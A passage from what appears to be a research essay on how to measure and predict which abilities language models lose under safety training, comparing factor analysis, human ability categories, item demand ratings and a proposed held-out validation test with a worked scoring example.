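| Babbage | −1.38 → −1.20 | −0.14 → −1.65 | −0.57 → −0.58 |
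| Curie | −0.34 → −0.19 | 0.10 → −0.99 | −0.44 → −0.49 |
| Davinci (version 002) | 0.69 → 1.04 | 0.13 → 0.45 | −0.02 → 3.11 |

Across all 29 models, comprehension correlated positively with language modelling (0.43), but in the three smaller pairs, the InstructGPT version was slightly better at comprehension and much worse at language modelling. Across the whole sample, instruction-tuned models tended to score lower on language modelling (a correlation of −0.50) and higher on reasoning (0.44). Burnell and colleagues concluded that a change that improves one ability may impair another.

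The evidence is suggestive at best. The two versions in a pair may differ in more than the tuning, and the training taught models to follow instructions, not to refuse requests. Training a model to answer people instead of continuing text is also expected to reduce its language modelling performance. None of these comparisons was designed to test whether correlations between models predict losses within a model, and no published study appears to have tested this directly for safety training.

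Ruan and colleagues give the best reason to think that a few general abilities might still help predict the losses from safety training. They used components calculated from ordinary benchmarks to predict the gains that larger models would get from writing out their reasoning, even when they had fitted the prediction only to weaker models. Researchers could try to predict the losses from safety training in the same way, but they would need to apply the same safety training to many models and make a separate prediction for each task, since a model's general ability alone doesn't show which tasks will suffer.

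### Categories from human psychology

Another approach starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through decades of factor analysis of people's test results. It puts general intelligence at the top and about 16 broad abilities below it, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), knowledge, short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) adapts the scheme to AI by dividing ability into ten equally weighted parts: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A list like this is useful for noticing what a task set leaves out. For example, the ten papers compared earlier use 23 benchmarks, and none of them tests hearing. But the equal weights are a choice, and we can't tell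 from a list of human abilities whether the tasks under one heading will lose points together when a developer trains a model to refuse.

Ilić and Gignac tested part of the human scheme. They assigned three of their 12 tests to each of four abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The resulting statistical model failed because it gave negative values for variances, which cannot be negative. The data instead supported a general factor and one smaller factor that combined the reading and knowledge tests.

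The correlations show that the scheme went wrong on HellaSwag, in which a model picks a sensible continuation. Ilić and Gignac had classed it as fluid reasoning, but its correlations with the other two reasoning tests, both in mathematics, were only 0.45 and 0.58. Its correlations with the six reading and knowledge tests averaged 0.85, and its correlation with WinoGrande, a reading test, was 0.95. HellaSwag therefore had neither convergent nor discriminant validity as a test of fluid reasoning. Ilić and Gignac may merely have put it in the wrong class, but then its class has to be decided from the data and not from the theory.

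Human categories may not fit models because they describe how abilities vary among people, who have similar brains and learn in broadly similar ways. Models differ in size, training text and later training, so their abilities may separate along other lines. The *ADELE technical blog* says that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover human intelligence broadly enough for factor analysis, and that AI may need a different range of tests, just as children and adults need different ones. It cites the conflict between Burnell and colleagues' three factors and other researchers' single factor as an example of what happens when tests don't meet these conditions.

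*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* finds a single factor across ten benchmarks. Since the benchmarks all seem to measure much the same thing, it argues for adding tests of more basic and distinct cognitive tasks. A wider range of tests might well reveal more factors, but these would still describe differences between models.

### Rating what each item demands

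In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) classify individual test items instead of whole benchmarks. Their system, ADeLe, uses 18 scales for demands such as attention, logical reasoning, and knowledge of particular fields. A language model rates each item on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. A problem about drug doses might get a 3 for quantitative reasoning and a 4 for medical knowledge.

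The next step is to measure how a model's success rate falls as a demand rises. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Zhou and colleagues rated about 16,000 items from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 models. Using the ratings, they predicted whether a model would solve an item, and were right about 88% of the time for well-known models such as GPT-4o.

Rating items by the abilities they require has a clear advantage over factor analysis for measuring capability cost. The ratings depend on the items and not on which other models are in the sample, so a tester could profile one model before and after safety training. If its level for quantitative reasoning fell from 4.0 to 3.2 while its levels for other abilities held steady, the tester would know which items the model had become more likely to fail, including items on benchmarks nobody had run.

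However, a method that predicts whether a model will solve an item may not predict which items it will stop solving after safety training. Safety training can also lower scores for reasons that have little to do with task difficulty. Cai and colleagues' models stopped writing out their steps, and Fable 5's safeguards block easy biology questions along with hard ones. A scale for biological knowledge might detect the effect of the blocked questions, but it would show that effect as a loss of knowledge.

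### Groups based on what training changes

The most relevant evidence for grouping tests is how their scores respond to training. If two tests lose points together whenever developers safety-train a model, either can stand in for the other, even if they seem to draw on different mental abilities. Harmon and colleagues did something similar in their study of forgetting. They sorted about 100 small tests into nine groups so that the tests in each group showed similar trends in forgetting and improvement: common sense, culture, logic, knowledge, language, liberal arts, mathematics, safety, and science and technology.

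The groups do not match the familiar benchmarks. MMLU's subjects fall into six of the nine groups, which is another reason not to treat an MMLU average as a measure of a single ability. Some placements are hard to explain by topic, such as an object-counting exercise in the knowledge group alongside general trivia and children's reading-comprehension stories.

Harmon and colleagues studied general post-training, so their groups may not suit refusal training. Their science and technology group puts virology, chemistry and computer security together with astronomy, accounting and marketing. Scores in these subjects may well change in similar ways when a model learns to follow instructions. But if the model learns to refuse dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, its scores in virology and computer security could fall sharply while those in astronomy and marketing stay the same.

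Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they group tests because the scores fell together and then cite the falls as evidence that the group is real. Suppose safety training lowers the true score on each of 100 tests by exactly 2 points, and chance adds a typical error of 3 points to each measured loss. A researcher who sorts the tests into a heavily affected half and a lightly affected half will find an average loss of 4.4 points in the first and an average gain of 0.4 in the second. Chance produced the whole gap. If the researcher trained and tested the model again, both halves would lose about 2 points on average.

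### A test that avoids the circle

The way out is to form the groups on some safety-training methods and use them to predict the losses from others. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Apply several safety-training methods to several models, and measure the loss on many small tests.
2. Set one method aside and group the tests by how their scores changed under the remaining methods.
3. Choose one test to represent each group.
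4. Measure the losses from the method set aside on these representatives, and use each to predict the losses on the rest of its group.
5. Repeat with each method set aside in turn.

The predictions need something to beat. The simplest rival ignores the groups and predicts the average loss of the representatives for every other test. A score for the groups is then

improvement = 1 − (squared errors with groups ÷ squared errors without groups)

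Suppose algebra represents one group and history the other, and a model trained with the new method loses 10 points on algebra and 1 on history. The predicted losses based on the groups are then 10 for geometry and 1 for law, while the rival prediction is 5.5 for both. If the actual losses are 9 and 2, the squared errors add up to 2 with the groups and 24.5 without them, which gives a score of 0.92. If the losses are 2 and 9 instead, the predictions based on the groups are much less accurate than the rival prediction, and the score is negative.

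The ability groups should also have to predict losses better than other ways of dividing the tests, including by topic, by ADeLe's ratings and by answer format. Answer format is a strong alternative because, in each of Cai and colleagues' three models, the losses on MMLU and CSQA were within about 1 point of each other. Both tests ask for a single letter, though MMLU tests mostly academic knowledge and CSQA tests common sense. If answer format predicts losses better than ability does, testers should choose their benchmarks by format first. The angles in Young's theory could also be compared with the ability groups, if someone measured them before the safety training.

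The researcher should set aside whole models as well as methods, because results for different methods can share an error in the same model's baseline score. R1-7B's HumanEval score rose by nearly the same amount with WJ-40K as with SafeChain, so one result predicts the other almost perfectly, but both probably reflect the same faulty baseline score. Methods that are nearly copies of each other would also make prediction too easy, so the set should include methods that work differently, such as training on refusals and training on careful reasoning about a request.

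Nobody seems to have run this test, but much of the material for it exists. Xie and colleagues trained one model, s1.1-7B, separately on three safety datasets. Scoring the original and the three resulting models on Harmon and colleagues' small tests would be enough for a first attempt. A convincing answer would need more models and several training runs of each.
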